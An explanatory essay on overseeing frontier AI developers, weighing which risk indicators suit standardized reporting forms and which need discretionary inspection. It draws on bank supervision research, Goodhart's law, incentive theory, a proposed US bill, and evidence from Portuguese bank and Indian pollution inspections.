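# Which frontier AI risk indicators can be standardized and which need discretionary inspection

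## What are frontier AI risk indicators, and how can an overseer obtain them?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. These companies are difficult to oversee from outside because they hold most of the information about how dangerous their models are. A risk indicator is a piece of information about a developer or its models that helps an overseer estimate the chance or size of serious harm. For example, a very large training run is not itself harmful, but it is a reason to examine the resulting model more closely.

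The main candidates are of quite different kinds. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer might report 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its newest model. A model inventory lists the models a developer holds or uses, with specified facts about each, such as its name, the date its training ended and whether the public can use it. Security controls mainly protect a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that a thief would need to run the model. For example, a developer might require two people to approve any copying of the weights.

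Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. For example, an unreleased model might write code for its own successor. Emerging capabilities are things that models have only recently become able to do, such as finding a flaw in banking software when they could not do so two months earlier. Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that shape how people in an organization treat safety when nobody is checking. It affects, for example, whether an engineer who spots a problem the evening before a launch expects to be heard or to get into trouble. The quality of decisions concerns whether the executives who approved that launch had seen the bad test result, and why they went ahead.

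### One question, two channels

An overseer can collect this information through a standard form or discretionary inspection. With a standard form, every covered developer answers the same predefined questions in the same way. In discretionary inspection, the inspector chooses what to ask for, whom to interview and what to follow up, and judges what the answers mean. For example, an overseer could use either method to find out how a company uses its unreleased models.

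To put that question on a form, the overseer first has to decide what it means. The form might have one row for each model that employees can use and the public cannot, with columns for the date use began, the number of employees with access, the tasks (from a fixed menu such as writing code, running experiments or testing security), and whether the model can act without a person's approval. Because every company fills in the same boxes on the same day, a small staff can read all the returns in an afternoon, compare them with last quarter's, and notice that the number of employees with access at one company has gone from 40 to 4,000. But two companies can both tick "writing code" even if an engineer reads every line at one, while hundreds of copies of the model rewrite training software overnight at the other. And if a company uses a model in a way nobody had thought of when the form went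 out, it reports that use under "other", if at all.

An inspector with the same question might start from the access records and see that an automated account makes most of the requests to the model. She asks which team owns the account, and the team's manager explains that the model has been choosing which experiments to run since the spring. She asks who agreed to that and on what evidence, then requests the minutes of the meeting and an hour with the person who objected. She had not planned any of these questions. After days of work, she produces a few pages of judgment that a colleague cannot easily compare with a few pages about another company. A different inspector might have started with a different team and never learned that the model was choosing experiments.

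An inspection can be done by a supervisor, an independent verification organization (IVO) or an embedded evaluator. A supervisor is a public official with continuing powers to gather information from a firm and discretion over how to act on it. An IVO is a private body that government licenses to assess developers. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period, with access to its staff, records or systems. The evaluator may be there only because the company agreed.

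### The case for supervision, and its costs

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Peter Wills for the research organization GovAI, defines supervision as strong powers for public servants to gather information, combined with discretion to act on what they learn. The model is bank oversight, in which supervisors read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before they reach the market, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Gathering information beyond the standard return also takes discretion, because officials have to choose what to ask for.

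Wills proposes that legislators forbid certain AI activities, such as training a model with compute above a set threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then request more information about particular systems, sit in on internal meetings and review what the company knows about a model's limits. On his account, this discretionary access adds information the company has not made public, including new capabilities known only to its staff and the company's own use of its AI tools. Supervisors' responses could range from informal guidance to delaying a launch and, in extreme cases, revoking a licence.

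Wills concedes that wide discretion fits poorly with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. Supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that can pay them far more than government does, which is a weak form of regulatory capture. They may also be too strict and hold back useful products. Companies may not know how to comply, oversight may expand beyond its original scope, and an agency that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers. Wills thinks supervision is still justified despite these risks, but the underlying paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use it only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed.

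A more demanding version is called dedicated continuous supervision. "Dedicated" means that the regulator assigns particular staff to a firm for long enough to learn its systems, people and habits. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest and most important bank holding companies. "Continuous" means that information flows all the time, not only at a yearly examination or a product launch. Supervisors don't have to work in the company's building. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors keep offices at power plants, where the hazards are physical, but British bank supervisors mostly work from their own premises.

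The argument for this version is that periodic reports alone are not enough to oversee firms that are complex and change quickly. A company that knows what the next report will ask can game the indicators, which means improving their reported values without reducing the risks they stand for. It can't prepare in the same way for questions the supervisor hasn't thought of yet. An outsider who visits a complex company once a year also spends much of the visit learning how it is organized. A bank can fail between two scheduled examinations, and an AI developer's position may change as fast. Evaluations that cluster around product releases would also miss dangers that arise earlier, when a company uses its most advanced model for AI research before the public knows about it.

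Such attention is expensive, which may be why it is rare outside finance and nuclear power. It makes sense only where accidents can do great damage and there are few firms to oversee. Frontier AI arguably meets both conditions for now, with between three and six US companies at the leading edge, but cheaper training could increase that number and force regulators to ration their attention.

The argument is compatible with using standardized forms. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading them. Automated systems can screen every trade in US securities markets only because the data arrive in a rigidly standard format, but these systems miss much of the unexpected information that supervisors find by less structured means. Whether oversight is continuous is therefore separate from whether it is discretionary,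 since a regulator can receive a form every day and an inspector with complete freedom may visit only once a year.

The weaknesses are serious, and close supervision makes one of them, capture, worse. Officials who spend years with one firm may come to see the world as its managers do, and because they promise confidentiality in exchange for candour, outsiders have little chance to notice when they are too lenient. Regulators' remedies include moving supervisors between firms at least every five years, imposing a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job with a supervised company, and examining one issue across many firms at once. The last practice became more common after 2008, when critics said that supervisors had studied each bank closely but overlooked how banks could cause one another to fail. Supervisors also depend on the firm to select and summarize what they see, since no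 team of 20 can read everything a large company writes, and employees can always settle a matter in unrecorded conversations.

Comparisons with other industries are only limited evidence that close supervision works. Public fear of reactor accidents may explain the close supervision of nuclear power just as well as its effectiveness does. Banks and reactors also have widely accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, and frontier AI has no equivalent. Advocates take this as a further reason for flexibility, but it also leaves inspectors with less to check a company's account against. How much inspectors find that reports miss is an empirical question.

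### How the FRONTIER Act mixes the two

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9925), combines both channels and shifts the balance between them as companies grow. It addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

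The lowest tier covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Such a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Some of the report's contents, such as the release date, languages and types of output, would fit on a standard form more easily than others, such as the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. The developer must also report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, and state whether it involved internal use of a model.

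A developer becomes "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and register with the Department of Commerce. The registration form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the company's models. A large developer also sends a summary of its assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless it agrees on another schedule with the department. Once a year, it hires an independent auditor, who gets timely access to records, staff and systems. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has substantially followed its own framework, but also reviews internal controls.

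A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending over the same period is "very large" and must also retain an IVO. The IVO has a broader task than the auditor. It assesses whether the framework, the governance and the safeguards are adequate, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months, and must file a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. It also reviews models that the company uses only internally.

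Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes access to unredacted material "at any time", but the bill itself provides for "timely access upon request". That wording gives the developer notice and leaves room to argue about what counts as timely. The developer may also impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, and the IVO has to record in its report any material limit on what it could see.

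The arrangement splits supervision, as Wills defines it, in two. The IVO, a private body that the developer retains, gathers most of the information. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model, but only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce officials can order extra assessments and call for the unredacted reports and the material behind them, but the decision still rests with people who know the company less well than the IVO does.

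The bill is some way from becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and as of early September LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no step beyond referral to two committees. Later that month Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she released an outline under which stronger state laws would survive, but the full text had still not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors.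 That would again put one indicator through both channels. If the bill has not passed when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026), it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### A first sort

The bill divides duties mainly by company size. A common first approach is to divide them by indicator instead, on the intuition that forms can cover whatever can be counted or ticked off, while inspectors should handle whatever takes understanding. The table presents this division as a hypothesis, and evidence could overturn any of its rows. For instance, the security row would be in doubt if two companies could give identical answers and still differ widely in how hard they are to steal from.

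| Indicator | Channel under the first sort (hypothesis) | Intuition behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Standard form | One number, in a known unit |
| Model lists | Standard form | Countable items with set facts about each |
| Security controls | Standard form | A control is in place or it is not |
| Internal deployment | Discretionary inspection | The risk depends on how staff use the model |
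| Emerging capabilities | Discretionary inspection | Nobody can list them in advance |
| Safety culture | Discretionary inspection | Habits show in conduct and conversation |
| Quality of decisions | Discretionary inspection | Someone has to weigh the reasons |

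## What makes an indicator fit for a standard form?

Research on banking distinguishes hard from soft information, which is a more exact way to sort indicators than an initial sort by whether they look countable. *Information: Hard and Soft* (Liberti and Petersen, 2019) describes hard information as quantitative, easy to store and easy to pass on impersonally. Its content does not depend on who collected it. A borrower's income last year is hard, because a clerk can copy the figure from a tax return and a colleague in another city can use it without knowing the clerk or the borrower. A loan officer's impression that the borrower is honest is soft. It depends on how the borrower answered an awkward question and on how well the officer judges people, and a colleague who reads "seems honest" in the file can't learn either from it.

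Soft information can be turned into a number without becoming hard. An inspector could rate the candour of a developer's managers as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. That score is easy to store and send, but it is still soft if a colleague would have given the same managers a 4. To harden it, the overseer has to attach an agreed description to each score, so that a 4 means, for example, that managers volunteered at least one problem the inspector had not asked about. Two inspectors may then agree, but the score no longer reflects whether the problem was trivial or whether the head of finance kept interrupting.

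A bank can accept this loss because it makes thousands of loans and can check its scores against the borrowers who later default. An overseer of five developers has few cases and may have no catastrophes to check the scores against. Adding scores together doesn't make them less subjective. If half the points in an overall safety rating come from server logs and half from an inspector's impressions, the total still depends on the inspector.

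Soft information can become harder over time. Liberti and Petersen point out that technology changes how people collect, process and communicate information, as well as their incentives to use or misuse it. An overseer might once have had to ask around to learn which teams used a model, but a company that logs every request can now count them.

### When it pays to define the question in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content officials settle before people act, with standards, whose content a court or official settles afterwards. Despite its name, a standard form works like a rule, while a legal standard such as "take reasonable care" is closer to inspection. Rules take more work to write than standards but less work each time someone applies them, so defining a requirement in advance is worthwhile when the same situation recurs often.

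Suppose one good question, with its definitions and a trial run, takes 200 working days to design. Each answer then takes one day to prepare and read, while an inspector would need 11 days to learn the same thing without the form. Each use saves ten days, so 20 uses make up for the design time. Five developers that answer every quarter reach 20 uses in a year. If they answer once a year, they need four years, and by then the technology may have made the question obsolete.

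The small number of developers makes standard forms harder to use, but how often a situation recurs matters more, and that varies by indicator. Five companies may handle thousands of requests for access to model weights in a month, most of them alike. The same companies may decide to launch a flagship model only ten times a year in total, for different reasons each time.

Kaplow also separates when a requirement is set from how detailed it is. A form's content is set in advance whether it has five questions or 500. The longer form can draw finer distinctions, so it should flag fewer harmless cases and miss fewer dangerous ones, but it is more work for everyone who fills it in.

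Sometimes an overseer needs a definition that can be applied in advance, even if it is crude. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how specific the requirements for frontier AI should be, notes that developers must be able to tell whether a duty applies to them before they have to comply with it. A model's capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so it would make little sense for a duty that applies before training to depend on whether the model will turn out to have a certain capability. The developer doesn't know that yet, but it does know roughly how much compute it plans to use.

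### What reporting does to effort

A reported number can also change what people at the company work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who pays someone to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a proposal to tie teachers' pay to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the narrow skills in the test. Some teachers might also cheat, like one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. But even an honest teacher would have reason to shift her time toward the tested skills.

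In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into a measured task and an unmeasured one. When the employer can measure the first task exactly, and it is worth having the agent do both, the best reward per unit of measured effort is:

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra work on the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it. If the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best reward for the measured task is B₁. If they compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward is smaller. It can be zero or negative even when the measured task is valuable and the measurement is perfect. If doing one task makes the other easier,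 C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is larger than B₁.

Suppose a company has 10 units of effort to split between two safety tasks, only one of which it reports to an overseer. The reduction in risk is the sum of the square roots of the effort on each task, so each additional unit of effort on a task helps less than the one before.

| Effort on reported task | Effort on unreported task | Risk reduction from reported task | Total risk reduction |
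|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An overseer who reads only the reports sees a 41 percent improvement between the top row and the bottom one, while total risk reduction falls by 29 percent. To get back to 4.47 through the reported task alone, the company would have to double its total effort to 20 units. Moving two units of effort to the reported task lowers total risk reduction by only about 2 percent, and most of the loss comes from abandoning the unreported task altogether. In the version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where the agent finds effort equally burdensome on every task, the agent does abandon the unreported task, because any positive reward for the measured task draws all the effort there.

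Unlike a wage, a report creates pressure only if someone reacts to it, such as an official, a customer or a journalist. A developer can also hire more people, whereas the total effort in the example is fixed. The model does fit developers in one respect. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some useful work without extra pay, and developers likewise do safety work that no one requires. A badly chosen form could displace that work.

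Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why contracts for remodelling a home rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the owner, while commercial construction contracts often do include one. They propose that commercial buildings are more standardized, so the buyer can specify and monitor quality, and the builder can't easily save time by doing careless work. A homeowner who can't judge the workmanship does better to pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed. Similarly, piece rates in factories are fairly rare, and firms that use them often check quality closely.

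Whether an indicator suits a standard form therefore depends partly on what else the overseer of AI developers can see. Requiring reports on one safety task is less risky when inspectors look at the tasks that compete with it. Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could do the same with two teams, but this would help only if funding the reporting team didn't reduce the other team's budget.

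The same problem arises in company accounts. *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* models a manager who discloses more hard information, such as earnings. Investors are then better informed overall, which lowers the company's cost of capital. But the manager cuts spending on intangibles, whose value is soft information, to raise reported earnings, and the company invests less well. An overseer could likewise become better informed about an AI developer while the developer became less safe. Both papers are theoretical, and the size of the effect at an AI developer is unknown.

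### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities. That wording is too sweeping to sort indicators with, because some measures remain good after they become targets.

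*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. In the regressional variant, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks some cases that score well for other reasons. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the extremal variant, pressure to score well pushes the proxy into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. A company that runs 50 safety tests may well be more careful than one that runs five, but a company that runs 5,000 may have automated trivial ones.

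In the causal variant, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, careful companies may log many near misses because their staff are attentive. Ordering companies to log more near misses would then lengthen the log without making anyone more attentive. Of the four variants, only the adversarial one involves someone setting out to game the measure, so a form can mislead an overseer even when every company fills it in honestly.

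Mathematical work suggests when pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the true goal and when it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that the form depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal. A long tail, which makes enormous gaps more common, favours the strong form. Their proof treats the gap as independent of the goal, which real gaps may not be. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the nature of the effect stays the same when extreme values of both the goal and the gap are rare. They also construct a case with common extreme gaps in which pushing the measure too far does harm.

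These results describe what happens when someone optimizes a measure very hard, and a quarterly return may never create that much pressure. They still suggest checking how far an answer could be from the truth. A company might misstate the end date of a training run by a few weeks, but its estimate of the chance that a model will help someone cause a disaster could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

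### The case for forms

Inspection has defects too, and some are worse in a small industry like frontier AI, where developers compete directly. If an inspector spends three weeks on one company's launch and three days on another's, the first company loses sales while it waits. Neither that company nor a court can easily tell whether its model deserved the extra attention or the inspector distrusted its managers. With a form, both companies answer the same questions by the same date, and each can see that the other had to do the same.

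Forms also let companies plan, because a developer can find out cheaply in March what it will have to report in June. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can learn cheaply what it requires before they act than when its content is decided afterwards. Where officials decide the requirements case by case, a company also has reason to exaggerate its compliance costs, which it knows far better than the official does.

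Forms let an overseer compare companies easily and add up figures for the whole industry. The figures stay on record after the official who requested them changes jobs, whereas much of what an experienced inspector knows about a company is lost when she leaves. Once a form exists, it also takes little work to run.

Standard forms also make regulatory capture harder to hide. If a company's returns show 4,000 employees using an untested model and officials do nothing, anyone else with access to the returns, such as a legislator or an auditor, can ask why. This advantage disappears if only the officials see the returns.

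Companies can also game inspections. They can coach their staff, choose which documents to show first and assign their most charming managers to the visit. If a favourable impression brings lighter oversight, companies have a reason to cultivate it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention related work on how decision processes inside organizations can draw effort away from production and into politicking. Inspectors who rely on their impressions could divert a developer's effort in the same way.

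All of this has to be weighed against an inspector's ability to follow up on an unexpected answer. In principle, forms work better when the overseer knows what to ask and doubts that its officials are impartial or that it has enough of them, while inspection works better when the overseer doesn't yet know what to ask.

### Five questions to ask of an indicator

These arguments give an overseer a test to apply to one indicator at a time. The number of safety staff at a developer is a useful example because it is clearly countable and so seems suited to a standard form.

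1. Can the overseer define the indicator in advance? The definition has to settle most cases before they arise and last long enough to repay the work of writing it. "Employees whose main job is to find or reduce risks from models" is a workable start.
2. Would two people count it alike? The overseer can give two clerks the same staff list and compare their totals. If one arrives at 60 and the other at 140, because they disagree about engineers who build content filters, the definition needs more work.
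3. Does it mean the same at different firms? One developer may have a safety department of 100 people. Another may spread 100 people with the same skills across its product teams, where safety takes up a third of each person's week. The second company could correctly report zero.
4. Can an outsider recompute it from the developer's records? If so, it is an auditable measure. Payroll records would confirm that 100 people hold certain job titles, but they would show little about what those people do all day.
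5. Does it still track risk once firms know that they have to report it? A good way to find out is to look for the cheapest way to improve the figure. Here a company can give 50 engineers new job titles in an afternoon, and no model becomes any safer.

Safety headcount can be defined tolerably well and, with some work, counted consistently. But it is hard to compare between firms and easy to game, and payroll records can verify only part of it. So the intuition behind the first sort that countable things belong on forms is unreliable.

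An indicator that fails one question may still belong on a form, depending on which question it fails. If a figure means different things at different firms, the overseer can compare each firm with its own past instead of ranking firms against each other. If the records can't confirm a figure, an inspector can look into it separately. Failing the first question is more serious, because the overseer then has nothing definite to ask for. The answers can also change with the technology, so the decision to put an indicator on the form should be open to review.

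How strictly an overseer should apply the test depends on what the answer will decide. *From Principles to Rules* describes training compute as only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn only a proxy for risk. Compute is therefore a weak basis for declaring a model safe or dangerous. It may be good enough as a first filter, since a developer whose model exceeds the threshold then has to carry out a thorough risk assessment, which determines whether further duties apply. Missing a dangerous model is a worse error than catching a harmless one, because it may mean that nobody outside the company examines the model, whereas catching a harmless one only leads to an unnecessary assessment.

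### Definition, collection and interpretation

An overseer can standardize an indicator in part, by fixing its definition, how the information is collected, or how the result is interpreted, and leaving the rest to inspectors' discretion. Large banks' regular reports, for example, have fixed contents and dates, but supervisors decide what a change in the figures means. Conversely, an inspector can choose whom to interview and then score the answers against a fixed guide.

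| Method | Definition | Collection | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: crossing it triggers a duty |
| Regular figures for officials to read | Fixed | Fixed | Open |
| Structured narrative | Fixed headings, open content | Fixed | Open |
| Signed attestation | Fixed statement | Fixed | Made by the signatory, who answers for it |
| Sampled evidence | Fixed type of record | Random draw | Fixed or open |
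| Scored interview | Fixed | Open | Fixed |
| Free inspection | Open | Open | Open |

In a structured narrative, every company writes in its own words under the same headings. An overseer might ask for half a page each on what a model does inside the company, who can stop it, and what has gone wrong since the last report. Officials can compare the companies heading by heading, but they can't add up the answers. Free text lets companies include context that a menu of fixed answers would exclude, but it also lets them be vague, and a company's lawyers may settle on a paragraph they can reuse every quarter.

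A signed attestation is a fixed statement that a named executive confirms, ideally with a penalty for knowingly signing a false one. It works best when the statement is specific. An executive who signs "no one outside the security team can copy the weights without a second person's approval" has good reason to check first that this is true. A signature under "our safeguards are adequate" gives the overseer a clear record of who was responsible, but whether the safeguards are adequate is still as much a matter of judgment as before.

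With sampled evidence, the overseer draws cases at random and the company hands over the records for those cases. Suppose a developer approved 400 changes to its safety systems last year and the overseer draws 20. If one approval in ten was improper, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred was improper, the chance is less than 20%, so a small sample will usually catch common failures but miss rare ones. Random sampling also weakens the claim that only discretion can defeat gaming, because the company can't predict which files it will have to show, even though no official chooses them. The company could still leave an embarrassing approval off the list, so someone has to check that the list is complete before the draw.

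## Do inspectors find things that standard reports miss?

To answer this question, researchers need a field where firms both file standard reports and receive inspectors, so they can compare what each method finds. The best evidence comes from banking. A field experiment with polluting factories in India adds evidence on whether inspectors do better when they choose which factories to visit.

### Losses that banks had not reported

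The most direct evidence comes from Portugal. After the country accepted an international rescue loan in 2011, its central bank organized inspections of the eight largest banking groups, which together held about 80% of the banking system's assets. These banks already reported the value of their loans, and the inspectors had to check whether those values were right. They had unusual freedom to do so. They went through selected loans one at a time, questioned loan officers, and could seek information from the borrowers.

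*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues) studies two rounds of these inspections. In 2012 the inspectors reviewed €39 billion of loans to 2,856 firms, mainly in construction and real estate, and concluded that the banks had to set aside another €861 million for losses. In 2013 they reviewed €53 billion of loans to 2,206 firms across the economy and found a further shortfall of €1.1 billion. Each shortfall was a little over 2% of the loans reviewed. That is a serious error, because a bank with €8 of its own capital behind every €100 of loans would lose a quarter of that capital to an unreported loss of €2.

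A bank can avoid reporting a loss by lending more money to a firm that can't repay, so that the old loan never goes into default. Economists call such firms zombies, and Bonfim and colleagues count a firm as one if its debts exceed its assets. After the 2013 inspections, the inspected banks became 3.7 percentage points less likely to give a zombie firm new credit in a given quarter, a drop of a fifth from the usual rate of about 18%. The estimate compares inspected with uninspected banks, zombies with healthy firms, and the year before the inspection with the year after. The inspected banks were larger, which could distort the result, but the drop was 4.8 points when the researchers compared only the four smallest inspected banks with the four largest uninspected ones. Their 2020 working paper had put the effect at 4 to 9 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

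The effect was also narrow. After the 2012 round, the inspected banks cut new credit to zombies in construction and real estate by 4.4 points, but their lending to zombie hotels and restaurants did not measurably change. If fear of the next visit had made the banks generally more careful, lending to those firms should have fallen too. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that banks changed course only where inspectors had forced them to admit losses. The comparison is imperfect because the inspectors also looked at some tourism firms. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a strict inspection of one part of a company will improve the rest.

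Earlier research cited by Bonfim and colleagues found that stricter capital requirements in Portugal had not reduced zombie lending, because the requirements gave banks more reason to avoid admitting losses. This is the kind of gaming described in the previous section. The inspectors could counter it because they did not have to rely on the banks' own valuations.

The two rounds took 58 central bank employees and 289 external auditors about 153,000 hours, or more than ten years of one person's work for each banking group. In 2013 each bank's own external auditor did the review, under guidelines from the central bank and an independent auditor. These auditors still found more than €1 billion in missing provisions. This is mildly encouraging for arrangements in which a developer hires its own assessor, as under the FRONTIER Act, provided that someone else sets the method.

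### How quickly the findings go out of date

US bank examiners summarize each visit in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), long known as the CAMEL rating after its five components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, tested these ratings against a statistical model that used only public accounting data. The model predicted failures better than the full set of ratings available at one time, which included both old and new ones. The ratings became noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter after examiners assigned them.

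The figures come from an earlier article, *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995). The model used seven items from each bank's quarterly report, including its equity, overdue loans and net income. Cole and Gunther first estimated how these items at the end of 1985 related to failures over roughly the next two years. They then entered the values for the end of 1987 and ranked 9,880 banks by their predicted chance of failing. Between April 1988 and March 1990, 244 of these banks failed. The table gives the share of these failures that were among the 10% of banks each method ranked worst.

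| Ratings included | Banks | Failures caught by examiners' ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the latest quarter | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| From the latest two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| From the latest three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| From the latest four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Of any age | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Across all the banks, each method flagged 988. The model identified about 215 of the failures and the ratings about 181. Among the 2,008 banks whose ratings were at least a year old, the model identified 95% of failures and the ratings only 59%. But more than three-quarters of the banks that the model flagged survived, so a flag justified a closer look at a bank but was a poor reason to close it.

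In the top row, examiners did only two points better than the model, although they had access to everything it used and much more. Cole and Gunther attribute this to examiners making banks write off bad loans or set money aside for them during the visit, corrections that then appear in the banks' reports. The model therefore relied partly on the examiners' own work. Its success doesn't show that reports would be as useful if nobody checked them, and the Portuguese shortfalls suggest that they wouldn't be.

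The test also puts examiners at a disadvantage because they try to rescue weak banks. A bank that they correctly rate 5 and then help to recover counts as a false alarm. Regulators didn't design the ratings to rank banks by their chance of failure, and five values are too few to rank banks finely, so Cole and Gunther had to break ties by averaging the five component scores.

Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, asked whether an old examination still adds anything once a supervisor has the latest report. They used 49,455 full examinations from 1989 to 1995 to build two models that predict a bank's next rating. One used only reported figures and basic facts such as the bank's region. The other also used the bank's previous rating. If the second model predicted better, the previous examination must have contained useful information missing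 from the latest reports.

A bank's previous rating improved the forecasts until it was between six and twelve quarters old. Among banks examined in 1990 whose previous rating was no more than six quarters old, the model that used the rating was correct about 75% of the time and the model without it about 67%. When the previous rating was older, both models were correct only about 40% of the time. Ratings more than twelve quarters old made the forecasts worse in most years.

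The two results are compatible. Cole and Gunther show that a rating more than six months old is a poor replacement for a current report, while Hirtle and Lopez show that it can still add useful information to one. For banks already rated 3 or worse, though, the old rating helped for only three to six quarters. Findings also became outdated faster in the early years of the sample, when the whole industry was in trouble. An overseer is therefore most likely to be relying on outdated findings when the institutions it oversees are in trouble.

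Hirtle and Lopez judge one examiner's rating by how well it predicts another's. If both examiners tend to miss the same problems, or the second is reluctant to contradict the first, the first rating will look more informative than it is. Bank failure is a more independent test. *The Contribution of On-Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model* (Wheelock and Wilson, 2005) finds that examiners' ratings help explain failures in a statistical model of how long banks survive.

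### Choosing where to look

Inspectors also have to decide where to spend their time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied this choice in an experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator normally chose which plants to visit. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants but required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied with pollution standards only slightly better than the others.

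In the 2014 working paper, plants in the group with extra visits were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. The programme succeeded by those measures, but it made the regulator no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the legal limit. An overseer that reports its performance as a number of inspections can make the same mistake as a developer that reports its number of safety tests.

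The researchers then used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. Half of the plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues find that inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio comes from the model because the experiment did not compare plants that differed only in how the regulator chose its visits.

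Inspectors' hunches can be valuable even when they are often wrong. Suppose that five plants out of 100 cause most of the pollution, and the regulator can visit ten. If it chooses at random, it will reach an average of 0.5 of the five worst polluters. If it follows its hunches and reaches two, it does four times as well, even though it misses the other three and wastes eight visits. Duflo and colleagues describe the regulator's information about pollution in Gujarat as poor, and find that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Discretion was valuable there even though officials often didn't know which plants were dirty.

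Standard reports can inform this choice. According to Cole and Gunther, US bank supervisors use statistical monitoring to visit banks sooner if their condition seems to be worsening, decide which parts of a bank to focus on, and send their most experienced examiners to the most troubled banks.

### When two examiners judge the same bank

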